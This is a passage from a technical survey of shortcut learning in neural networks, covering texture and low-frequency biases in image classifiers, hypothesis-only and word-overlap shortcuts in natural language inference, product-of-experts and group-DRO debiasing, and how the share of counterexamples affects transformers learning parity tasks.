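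A BagNet using 17-pixel patches reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, as good as AlexNet. One using 33-pixel patches, each about 2% of the image, reached 87.6%. Local cues are therefore enough to classify most of ImageNet, so a network can do well in default training while learning little else.

Because the scores add up, one can see which patches decided an answer. The patches that identified a tench, a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The network recognized book jackets by their lettering, which led it to confuse them with printed T-shirts. Some of these cues are textures and others are small shapes, but a designer would want the network to use few of them.

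That a task can be solved from patches doesn't prove that ordinary networks solve it that way. Brendel and Bethge therefore masked well-separated parts of an image, one at a time and then all together. If $\ell(x)$ is a class's score and $\delta_i$ is the change from masking part $i$, a BagNet satisfies

$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big[\ell(x) - \ell(x+\delta_i)\big].$$

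VGG-16 nearly satisfied this equation for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It also kept 79.4% accuracy, down from 90.1%, on images scrambled to remove the global layout while preserving local patterns. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more from the equation, so they combined distant parts to some extent.

Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check whether Stylized-ImageNet had really removed the local cues. Their top-5 scores for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image were:

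| Network | Photographs | Stylized images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The 30-point gap between ResNet-50 and the BagNet that scores 48.9% suggests that the full network used larger regions of the stylized images or the relations between those regions. The researchers go further and read the falling scores as a clear sign that these images force a network to integrate information over long distances. That claim is too strong, because guessing would score only 0.5%, so the BagNet still finds plenty of local evidence. This evidence is presumably pieces of outline, such as an ear or a wheel rim, that survive the repainting.

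### When texture is the right cue

In some tasks, the designers want the network to use texture. Tissue slides and fabric samples, for example, have no single object with an outline. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* that networks trained on such images often neglect the fine patterns and rely on coarser features.

They used the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across the image, and high-frequency ones carry fine detail. They set chosen frequencies to zero in the training and test images and trained a network from scratch each time. In a separate test, they removed one frequency band at a time from the test images and measured how much accuracy a trained network lost.

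On tissue slides, fabrics, ground surfaces and AI-generated images, most of the accuracy depended on a few of the lowest bands. For ground surfaces, the lowest band alone contributed 28%, and this rose to 47% when the researchers reduced the images to a quarter of their width. Yet networks trained without the lowest bands were up to 10% more accurate, and a ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88% on the tissue slides. Fine detail was the better predictor, but the networks used it less when shading and camera effects were available. Shah and colleagues' networks similarly relied on a noisy linear feature even though the slabs were perfectly predictive. This kind of shortcut is broader than the others because it lowers accuracy even on ordinary test data.

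Filtering out low frequencies raised accuracy most when the researchers added artificial fog to the test images. Fog cut the accuracy of the default networks by as much as 70%, and filtering raised it by up to 40%. But the researchers filtered the test images after adding the fog, and fog consists largely of low frequencies, so some of the gain must come from removing the fog itself, whichever rule the network had learned.

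Filtering can also create a new weakness. Blur barely affected the default networks, because it removes detail that they weren't using. The filtered networks depended on that detail, and their accuracy under blur sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On satellite images and galaxy photographs, filtering lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, so the low frequencies there held useful information. It still raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3% to 7%. On CIFAR-10, filtering made almost no difference.

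A preference for low frequencies is consistent with the preference for texture on ImageNet, because texture and high frequency aren't the same thing. The grey of elephant skin is a low-frequency cue, and a sharp outline contains high frequencies. Both preferences seem to arise because the networks learned whatever was easiest to extract.

Şirin and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. They froze the models and trained only a linear classifier on top. With CLIP, a general-purpose model, the four lowest bands contributed 14%, 8%, 15% and 11% of accuracy on ground surfaces, and accuracy dropped sharply without them. CONCH, a model for pathology, showed the same drop on tissue slides and scored 82%, below the small ResNet-50. The researchers suggest that training on captions rewards broad descriptions over fine detail. These results show reliance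 on low frequencies, but they don't meet the study's definition of a shortcut, which requires accuracy to improve when the low frequencies are removed. The frozen models had never trained on filtered images, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the drop. The results also don't show how a chat model that accepts images would do on the same task.

### A high shape share without good shape recognition

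The shape share is a ratio, so it can be high even when a network is bad at recognizing shapes. A network that picks the shape on 20 images out of 100, the texture on 5 and something else on the remaining 75 has a shape share of 80%. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in May 2026, gives a real case. It tested five top-performing networks on computer-generated objects with substituted textures. When the outline was the only cue to shape, the networks picked the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. That is a shape share of 56%, far above ResNet-50's in 2018 on a different test, but people picked the shape in 87% of trials. The researchers told people which cue to use, but this can't explain the whole gap, because the networks picked either the shape or the texture in only 62% of trials.

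A larger comparison, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, supports the same conclusion. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks of many designs. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), some pictures were solid black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, and some were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline. No network matched the human pattern in all conditions, and when only the silhouette identified the object, the networks consistently did worse than people. The unfamiliarity of the images may again explain some of the errors. Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle* reports that networks sometimes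 classified altered pictures as crossword puzzles, one of ImageNet's classes. Still, a rule based on overall shape ought to work on a silhouette, so the failures are evidence against the networks having learned such a rule, though they don't show what the networks use instead.

Geirhos and colleagues' 81% is therefore good evidence that their network stopped relying on texture, but weaker evidence about what it relied on instead. A network that added up pieces of outline, without regard to how they fit together, would also choose "cat" for the cat with elephant skin. The cue-conflict test can't distinguish this rule from one based on the whole shape, because style transfer preserves both the pieces of outline and their arrangement.

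In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, Kayyam (2026), who works at the chip company BrainChip, argues that more data or altered images will never fix the preference for texture, because it comes from the architecture of feed-forward convolutional networks. This is hard to reconcile with a ResNet-50 whose shape share almost quadrupled when only its training images changed. The argument is more plausible for the perception of whole shapes, though there is some evidence against that too. The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes experiments in which a version of AlexNet learned to join separate edge fragments into a contour, much as people do. Having each layer cover a somewhat larger part of the image than the one before helped. Variants restricted to small patches did much worse, even with layers on top that received the entire image. Joining fragments into a line is only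 a step towards recognizing an object by its shape. In *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) note that networks' heavy reliance on local texture had left open whether any current architecture supports human-like perception of whole shapes, and they introduce a new measure to investigate this.

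## Training a language model against one that sees only half the input

Geirhos and colleagues could scramble the texture of a photograph because the object stays recognizable without it. This rarely works for text. A network may rely too much on the word "not", but deleting the word would change the sentence's meaning. In 2019, three research groups therefore left the input intact and changed the training objective. They trained the network alongside a second one that sees only the part of the input that might offer a shortcut.

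They worked mainly on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each input is a pair of sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be true. If the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, then "entailment" is the label for the hypothesis that there are animals outdoors, "neutral" for the hypothesis that the dogs are chasing a stick, and "contradiction" for the hypothesis that they are sitting on a couch.

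### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

The SNLI dataset contains 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that these hypotheses contained clues to their labels. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without the premises. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, against about 35%. A stronger hypothesis-only classifier in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) reached 60.4% on the harder MultiNLI test set.

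Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" pointed to contradiction. Most captions describe an activity, so a worker in a hurry could contradict one by writing that the person was asleep. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" pointed to entailment, and long hypotheses tended to be neutral because workers had added plausible details. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on pairs written by language models. A classifier trained on one model's sentences does much better on another model's than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar patterns.

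Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best of three networks that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones.

### The HANS test

Another shortcut relies on comparing the two sentences, so a hypothesis-only classifier can't detect it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They built a shifted test called HANS, the same test on which 100 runs of BERT later scored so differently. In each of its 30,000 pairs, made from templates, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but only half the pairs are entailments, so guessing scores 50%.

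BERT scored 84% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs. On HANS, it almost always answered "entailment":

| What the hypothesis takes from the premise | Example of a false conclusion | BERT, true entailments | BERT, false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The judge called the lawyer, so the lawyer called the judge | 95% | 16% |
| An unbroken run of words | The senator near the lawyer danced, so the lawyer danced | 99% | 4% |
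| A complete clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist, so the actor slept | 98% | 16% |

Crowd workers also found HANS difficult, but they were about as accurate on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes don't suggest that they were using the overlap rule.

The rule is right for 89% of the MultiNLI training pairs with complete word overlap, with 2,158 pairs supporting it and 261 contradicting it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a network can handle these pairs with a separate rule about negation.

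BERT could represent a better rule. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, its score rose to about 100% in all six categories. But the added pairs did not always teach the intended rule. In one run, the researchers added passive premises that don't entail the hypothesis and withheld those that do. BERT then got every withheld pair wrong, perhaps because it had learned that passive premises never entail anything.

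### Adding a restricted model to the objective

*Product of experts* is a way to discourage a shortcut without collecting new examples. It combines the main model with a restricted model that can see only the suspect evidence, such as the hypothesis or a few measures of word overlap. If the main model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$ and the restricted model gives it $b_k$, the combined probability is

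$$q_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \log q_k = \log p_k + \log b_k + \text{constant}.$$

Training minimizes the cross-entropy of $q$, but this loss updates only the main model. At test time, engineers drop the restricted model and use $p$ alone.

Suppose the hypothesis is "Nobody is outdoors" and the correct label is contradiction. The word "nobody" is enough for the restricted model to give that label 90%, while the main model gives it 50%. Gradient descent pushes each of the main model's label scores by the target (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. Default training uses $p$ as the prediction, and the product uses $q$:

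| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model, $b$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, $p$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Product before rescaling | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.450 |
| Combined, $q$ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Push in default training | −0.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| Push with the product | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.05 |

Multiplying the two models' predictions makes the gradient on the main model about ten times smaller. Gradients also shrink in ordinary cross-entropy training once a network fits examples using a shortcut, which leaves it little signal to learn a better feature. Here, though, the restricted model already accounts for the easy examples, so the main model gains little by learning the shortcut too.

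Now suppose the premise is that the park is empty, so the correct label is entailment, and both models give the same probabilities as before. Adding the restricted model raises the push on entailment from +0.80 to +0.98 and changes the push on contradiction from −0.50 to −0.95. The main model therefore learns most from the examples that the restricted model gets wrong. If the restricted model gives each label a probability of one third, $q$ equals $p$ and training proceeds as usual.

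Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give a probabilistic justification for this training method. Suppose the suspect evidence and the remaining evidence are independent once the label is known, and all labels are equally common. By Bayes' rule, a label's probability given all the evidence is then proportional to its probability given the suspect evidence times its probability given the rest. If the restricted model supplies the first factor, the main model fits the data best by supplying the second.

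The method needs some examples that the restricted model can't predict. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) added a word to each SNLI hypothesis, and in a chosen share of the training pairs that word revealed the label. When the share was 90%, networks trained the default way lost about 20 points on a test where the word was random, while networks trained with the product lost at most about 5. At 100%, a restricted model that predicts every label perfectly leaves the main model with no gradient, so the main model learns nothing.

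A simpler alternative is to give less weight to the examples that the restricted model gets right. Clark and colleagues show where this fails by adding a token that usually ruled out one label without indicating which of the other two was correct. The restricted model gave the right label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so nearly all examples got about the same weight. With the token randomized, default training scored 68.1%, weighting 70.4% and the product 77.3%. The product did better because it uses all three probabilities, including the low one for the excluded label.

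### Gains on shifted tests, losses on ordinary ones

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) trained both models at the same time. They tested BERT and InferSent, an older and weaker sentence encoder. Besides inference, they used FEVER, where the task is to decide whether evidence supports a claim. Its shifted test pairs each claim with evidence for and against it, so the claim alone doesn't help.

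| Network and training data | Restricted model uses | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | Hypothesis | 90.5% → 90.1% | Hard pairs: 80.5% → 82.2% |
| InferSent, SNLI | Hypothesis | 84.2% → 80.4% | Hard pairs: 68.9% → 73.7% |
| BERT, MultiNLI | Hypothesis | 84.5% → 84.9% | Hard pairs: 77.6% → 79.2% |
| BERT, FEVER | Claim | 86.0% → 86.5% | Balanced claims: 56.5% → 66.3% |
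| BERT, MultiNLI | Word overlap and similarity | 84.5% → 84.2% | HANS: 61.9% → 66.3% |

InferSent's accuracy on the ordinary tests fell by nearly four points, while BERT's barely fell. Clark and colleagues got a similar gain on HANS, from 62.4% to 67.9%, but a larger loss on MultiNLI, from 84.2% to 83.0%. In their comparison, simple weighting did better on both tests.

The restricted model has to be able to use the shortcut that training is meant to discourage. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only model, which can't detect word overlap, BERT's score on HANS fell by 1.5 points. But He, Zha and Wang report large gains on HANS with a hypothesis-only model. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, since BERT's scores on HANS vary widely from run to run.

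### When the restricted model has learned something true

The method treats everything the restricted model can predict as a shortcut, but some of it is legitimate evidence. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a clue to entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and a network that never trains on sentence pairs linking the two words may not learn this. Word overlap is also legitimate evidence, but the network wrongly treats it as conclusive.

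He and colleagues found that training against a restricted model can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy. One of their restricted models saw the words of both sentences but not their order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI, and much of that accuracy must come from knowing what words mean. Training against it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy from 90.8% to 84.7%. A network that also ignores word order fell from 85.3% to 62.6%, because the restricted model had already accounted for most of what that network could learn.

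A second assumption is that the main model relies on the shortcut whenever the restricted model succeeds. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MultiNLI and FEVER pairs that both models labelled correctly. They removed one word at a time and measured how much each model's score for the correct label changed. On a third to a half of these pairs, the two models depended on clearly different words. In one example, the restricted model relied on "never" in the hypothesis, while the main model also used "worked" in the premise. Reducing the weight of such pairs wastes training data, though the main model could have been using a different shortcut.

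Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took premise-hypothesis pairs that a classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone. They rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was. A RoBERTa model with standard training on SNLI predicted the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% when a neutral pair became an entailment. The success of a hypothesis-only classifier therefore shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a model given the full input depends on it.

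### Learned weights and weak models

Clark and colleagues' reply to part of this problem is to let the main model decide how far to trust the restricted one on each example:

$$\log q_k = \log p_k + g(x)\log b_k + \text{constant}, \qquad g(x) \ge 0,$$

where training also learns the function $g$. They tested it with a token that usually matched the label and a second token that showed when the first was random. The plain product overcorrected. Where the first token was random, it gave the label named by that token only 22.5% on average, when an unbiased model would give it a third. With learned weighting, $g$ dropped to zero in those cases and the average was 34.5%. Accuracy on the shifted test rose from 71.9% to 75.8%.

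The gain was larger on a visual question-answering test in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. Default training scored 39.2%, the plain product 39.9% and learned weighting 48.7%. But the main model can also learn the shortcut and set $g$ to zero everywhere. Adding a penalty that discourages this raised the score to 52.1%, although the researchers had to choose the penalty's strength on the test set. On HANS, learned weighting reached only 64.0%, below the plain product, but it did not lower the score on MultiNLI.

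Learned weighting still requires someone to specify the suspect evidence. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the hand-built restricted model with a weak model that sees the whole input. By default, the weak model trains first, and the main model then trains in a product with it. The method relies on simplicity bias: a small network should learn mainly the easy rules. But an easy rule can also be correct. Amirkhani and Pilehvar tested a weak model of this kind on FEVER and found it a worse guide to the main model's behaviour than the claim-only model. On nearly half of the pairs, the words that affected the weak model's predictions differed from those that affected the main model's.

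Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce the effective amount of training data. Ideally, they write, training would still require the main model to solve the examples that the restricted model can solve, but would prevent it from using the same strategy. They suspect that this requires control over how the network processes individual examples.

### Planted shortcuts in small language models

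Training with a product of experts changes a network's answers, but the shortcut may remain in its internal activity. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) finds that such training makes the shortcut more accessible in that activity. Singh (2026) penalizes the internal activity directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from an ACL student workshop.

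Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, with three shortcuts. Singh planted two of them in SST-2, a dataset of positive and negative film-review sentences. One put negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case, and the other began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third, word overlap, occurs naturally in MultiNLI, and Singh strengthened it by choosing more training pairs that fitted it. When 99% of the training sentences followed the capitalization shortcut, Llama's accuracy on clean sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, no better than guessing, and Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

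To measure how the shortcut and the task relate inside a network, Singh trained two linear classifiers, called probes, on its internal activity. One predicts the label and the other predicts the shortcut. If their weights are $w_c$ and $w_s$, the overlap between the two directions is

$$\frac{|w_c\cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

This is the size of the cosine between them, so it is 0 at right angles. The new objective adds a penalty that discourages this alignment in the last layer. Singh compared it with default training and Just Train Twice. All three used 99% shortcut rates, and the table shows accuracy on tests where the shortcut doesn't help:

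| Shortcut | Model | Default | Just Train Twice | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 67.9% | 79.6% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 62.7% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 81.6% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 88.1% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

Llama's default score with capitals is 69.6% here instead of 49.0%, probably because this comparison used 10,000 training sentences, about 100 of them clean, rather than 2,000 with about 20 clean. Just Train Twice had few examples to give more weight to because its first Llama network made only 7 errors on the 10,000 sentences.

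The penalty helped with capitals and word overlap but not with the speaker prefix. Singh's explanation is that the network already kept the prefix separate from the task. A probe could read the prefix from the network almost perfectly, but the prefix's direction was nearly at right angles to the label's, with an overlap below 0.01 in both models. The penalty had more overlap to reduce for capitals, which started at 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma.

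This explains why the penalty had no effect, but not why the prefix still did harm. With default training, accuracy was 14.0 points lower for Llama and 11.5 points lower for Gemma when the prefix was absent. A network can use a shortcut even when the shortcut and the stable feature are at right angles, because its output can add contributions from both directions. In the linear task with a hundred examples, the two were also at right angles, and the classifier still followed the shortcut.

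The size of the gains needs checking. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points and both losses are exactly 0.2, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The penalty also had an advantage over the other two methods because its probes trained on a balanced set of examples in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label.

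## How the share of counterexamples decides the rule in parity tasks

A restricted model is useful when nobody has marked the training examples that contradict a shortcut. Engineers who know which examples these are can change their share of the training data directly. The usual advice is to divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and then either balance the groups or train to reduce the loss of whichever group has the highest. This has worked well on image benchmarks, but in one family of parity tasks balanced data was the worst choice.

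### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO) to large networks. Instead of the average loss over all examples, group DRO minimizes the average loss of the worst group,

$$\max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

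where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each example's update by its group's weight.

The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 of them show a water bird on land. With default training, the model classified 63.7% of images correctly in the group where its accuracy was lowest. Sampling every group equally often raised this worst-group accuracy to 88.0%. Group DRO raised it to 91.4%, with average accuracy falling from 97.0% to 93.5%.

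Group DRO produced large gains only with much stronger weight decay or early stopping, which kept the network from memorizing the rare examples. A large network can otherwise memorize every training example, which brings every group's loss close to zero and makes the network nearly optimal under both group DRO and the default objective. With standard settings, group DRO scored 41.1% on CelebA's worst group, the same as default training. Strong weight decay without group DRO lowered default training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%.

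Simple balancing later proved about as good as group DRO on most benchmarks. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded training examples until every group was the same size as the smallest. This left only 224 images on Waterbirds, yet the network scored 89.1% on the worst group, against 87.1% for group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI. All these methods used group labels on a validation set to choose settings, which is difficult when counterexamples are scarce. In some of the datasets that Delzer and Bender (2026) built for *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the validation set held two images from each rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

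Balancing probably owes much of its success on these benchmarks to the fact that they start from pretrained networks. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of such networks on held-out data. Worst-group accuracy improved only when the held-out groups were better balanced than the training groups. Since the earlier layers did not change, they must already have contained the features that the intended rule needs, and balancing only changed how much the output depended on them.

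A classifier can do nearly as well without exactly balanced groups. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of an ideal linear classifier for 117,649 mixes of four groups. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, but a tenth of the mixes scored at least 91.8%.

### Odd and even sums

Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers from random weights, so the networks had to learn the intended feature during training. Each input is a sequence of five integers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to predict the label from whether the largest integer is odd or even. For 3, 8, 15, 5 and 2, the sum is 33 and the largest integer is 15. Both are odd, so the shortcut gives the right label. For 3, 8, 14, 5 and 1, the sum is 31 but the largest integer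 is 14, so the shortcut gives the wrong label and the sequence is a counterexample.

The training sets all had 16,384 sequences and differed in how often the shortcut was right. The shifted test had 2,048 sequences on which it was always wrong. A run counted as a success if the network got the whole shifted test right at any check during 15,000 passes through the data, with one check every 100 passes. The networks had one or two layers, and each layer had one or two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the sequence. The table shows how many of 30 runs succeeded:

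| Shortcut right on | One layer, one head | One layer, two heads | Two layers, one head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of examples | 10 (33%) | 3 (10%) | 3 (10%) | 0 (0%) |
| 70% of examples | 2 (7%) | 3 (10%) | 8 (27%) | 13 (43%) |
| 90% of examples | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 16 (53%) | 23 (77%) |

The results for the one-layer, one-head networks fit the usual advice. When the shortcut was right on 90% of the training examples, these networks learned it, scored close to zero on the shifted test and stayed there. Contrary to that advice, the two-layer networks learned the intended rule more often when there were fewer counterexamples.

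### Why 50% is so hard

At 50% counterexamples, the shortcut carries no information about the label, so the failures in the top row are not cases of shortcut learning. The two-layer, two-head networks can express the intended rule, which has the lowest possible loss, but none of them learned it. Default training failed on multiplication in the same way.

Parity is hard to learn because learning part of the rule doesn't improve accuracy. A network that correctly classifies four of five integers as odd or even can still only guess whether the sum of all five is odd or even, because the fifth integer is equally likely to be either. Without the full rule, a network can only memorize the training sequences or fail to fit them.

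Attention measurements confirm that the shortcut played little part when it was right on 50% of examples. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the average correlation between an integer's size and the attention it received never exceeded about 0.30, compared with a peak of 0.98 when the shortcut was right on 90% of examples.

### Shortcut saturation

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut helps by becoming saturated, which happens in four steps:

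1. Early in training, the network learns the shortcut. It gets nearly all the examples that fit the shortcut right and nearly all the counterexamples wrong.
2. As the network becomes confident on the examples that fit, their loss and gradients shrink.
3. The counterexamples still have large gradients, so they now have more influence on the weights.
4. A two-layer network has room for a second computation, and the counterexamples' gradients build one that adds up all five integers. Accuracy on the shifted test rises to 100%, while accuracy on the other examples stays high.

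The second step is the same loss of gradient that causes gradient starvation, but here it is supposed to help.

For the third step, Chou and Hoang predict that when the shortcut is right on 90% of examples, a counterexample produces at least nine times as much gradient as an example that fits the shortcut, because $0.9/0.1 = 9$. Cross-entropy gives the same figure. A network that uses only the shortcut minimizes its loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 90%. Each example that fits pushes on the output with strength $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and each counterexample pushes the other way with strength 0.9. In the one-layer, one-head networks, the measured ratio was 8.8, and the two gradients pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. When the shortcut is right on 70% of examples, the predicted ratio is 2.3 and the measured ratio was 2.4.

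However, this ratio compares equal numbers of the two kinds of example. The training set has nine times as many examples that fit the shortcut as counterexamples, so the total pushes for and against the shortcut cancel, and a one-layer network can keep using it. A network stuck on the shortcut should therefore show a ratio of 9 to 1, so that ratio can't by itself explain why a network abandons the shortcut. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the ratio averaged 16.8 at the end of training and varied widely between runs. Chou and Hoang suggest that building the second computation further reduced the gradients from the majority examples. If so, the extra imbalance is partly a result of learning the intended rule.

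The attention heads do rely less on the shortcut in networks that succeed. At 90%, the two-layer, two-head networks that succeeded ended with 22% of their attention on the largest integer, compared with 62% for those that failed and 99% for the one-layer, one-head networks. A head that contributed to correct answers on both kinds of example first appeared after about 960 passes in networks with two heads per layer and after about 3,200 in those with one. One head may keep using the shortcut while another learns the sum. Chou and Hoang stress that these are correlations. They did not, for example, force attention away from the largest integer to see whether the network would then learn the intended rule.

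### Remainders after division by three

The pattern also appeared when the label was the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was the first integer's remainder. With three possible labels, a shortcut that is right a third of the time carries no information, and none of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks succeeded at that share. When the shortcut was right on 50% of examples, 90% of networks succeeded, and when it was right on only 15%, 93% did. A shortcut that is usually wrong still helps rule out one of the three labels.

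This result supports the claim that an informative shortcut helps, but it is hard to explain by saturation. Suppose the shortcut is right 15% of the time and the other two labels are equally common when it is wrong. The best prediction from the shortcut alone then has an average cross-entropy of

$$-0.15\ln 0.15 - 0.85\ln 0.425 \approx 1.01,$$

while guessing gives $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. At 50%, the figure is 1.04. The shortcut hardly lowers the loss in either case, so it can't make the gradients of most examples vanish. Yet these networks succeeded more often than those in the odd-and-even task.

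Another explanation is that learning the shortcut gives the network part of the intended rule. A network must learn which integers are odd to use the largest integer's parity, and it needs the same knowledge to find the parity of the sum. Chou and Hoang's measurements fit this explanation. They scored how well the heads' outputs separated odd from even integers, with a maximum possible score of 0.87. When the shortcut was strongest in the two-layer, two-head networks, this score was already 0.80 for those trained at 90%, compared with 0.29 for those trained at 50%.

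Earlier theory also describes parity as easier to learn when the data let a network learn in stages. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains that training on inputs where one bit value is more common than the other makes this possible, because simpler parts of the rule become informative. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) finds that fully connected networks trained on such inputs identify which bits matter but still make errors on balanced inputs, so it proposes starting with unbalanced inputs and changing the mix later.

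### Shortcuts that share nothing with the intended rule

If the shortcut helps by teaching part of the intended rule, a shortcut that shares nothing with that rule should not help. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) studied this case in fully connected networks, using parities of separate sets of bits as the intended rule and the shortcut. Networks learned the intended rule more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, and faster when it carried no information. With unlimited fresh examples, they still learned the intended rule eventually, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time.

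Paren's experiments with noisy parity features point to the same conclusion. Both a transformer and a fully connected network reliably learned a perfectly predictive 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples when it was the only feature in the data. Paren then added five easier features on separate bits, each right 60% of the time. With easy features of four or six bits, both networks struggled to use the perfect feature if it occupied ten bits or more, even with ten times as many updates. They fitted the training set almost perfectly, so they must have memorized much of it. The added bits also make the perfect feature harder to find, so the easy features may not be the only cause.

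These studies differ from Chou and Hoang's in other ways too. Qiu and colleagues used SGD, for example, and *The Rich and the Simple* found that networks trained with Adam relied on the intended feature more than those trained with SGD on the same kind of data. A direct test would keep Chou and Hoang's set-up but replace the shortcut with an extra symbol that saturates at least as easily and from which the network can learn nothing about parity.

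The effect of depth is less consistent than the effect of the share of counterexamples. When the task used remainders after division by 3 and the shortcut was the largest integer, one-layer, one-head networks did best, and half of them succeeded when the shortcut was right on 50% of examples. No two-layer design had a success rate above 27% at any share, and Chou and Hoang have no explanation for the reversal. When they returned to odd and even sums but used integers only up to 10, all ten two-layer, two-head networks succeeded at every share, including 50%. Balanced data is therefore a problem only when the intended rule is hard to learn without help.

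### What this means for reweighting

Chou and Hoang varied the data while keeping the training set the same size. They did not test group DRO, reweighting or subsampling, so their results don't show that these methods fail. If the shortcut was right on 90% of 16,384 examples, balancing the set by discarding most of those would leave only about 3,300 examples, which could cause other problems.

Reweighting keeps every example, but giving the groups equal weight from the start would make the shortcut useless under the weighted loss, as it is in the 50% condition. This would probably remove the help the shortcut gives. The effect of group DRO is harder to predict because its weights change with the losses during training.

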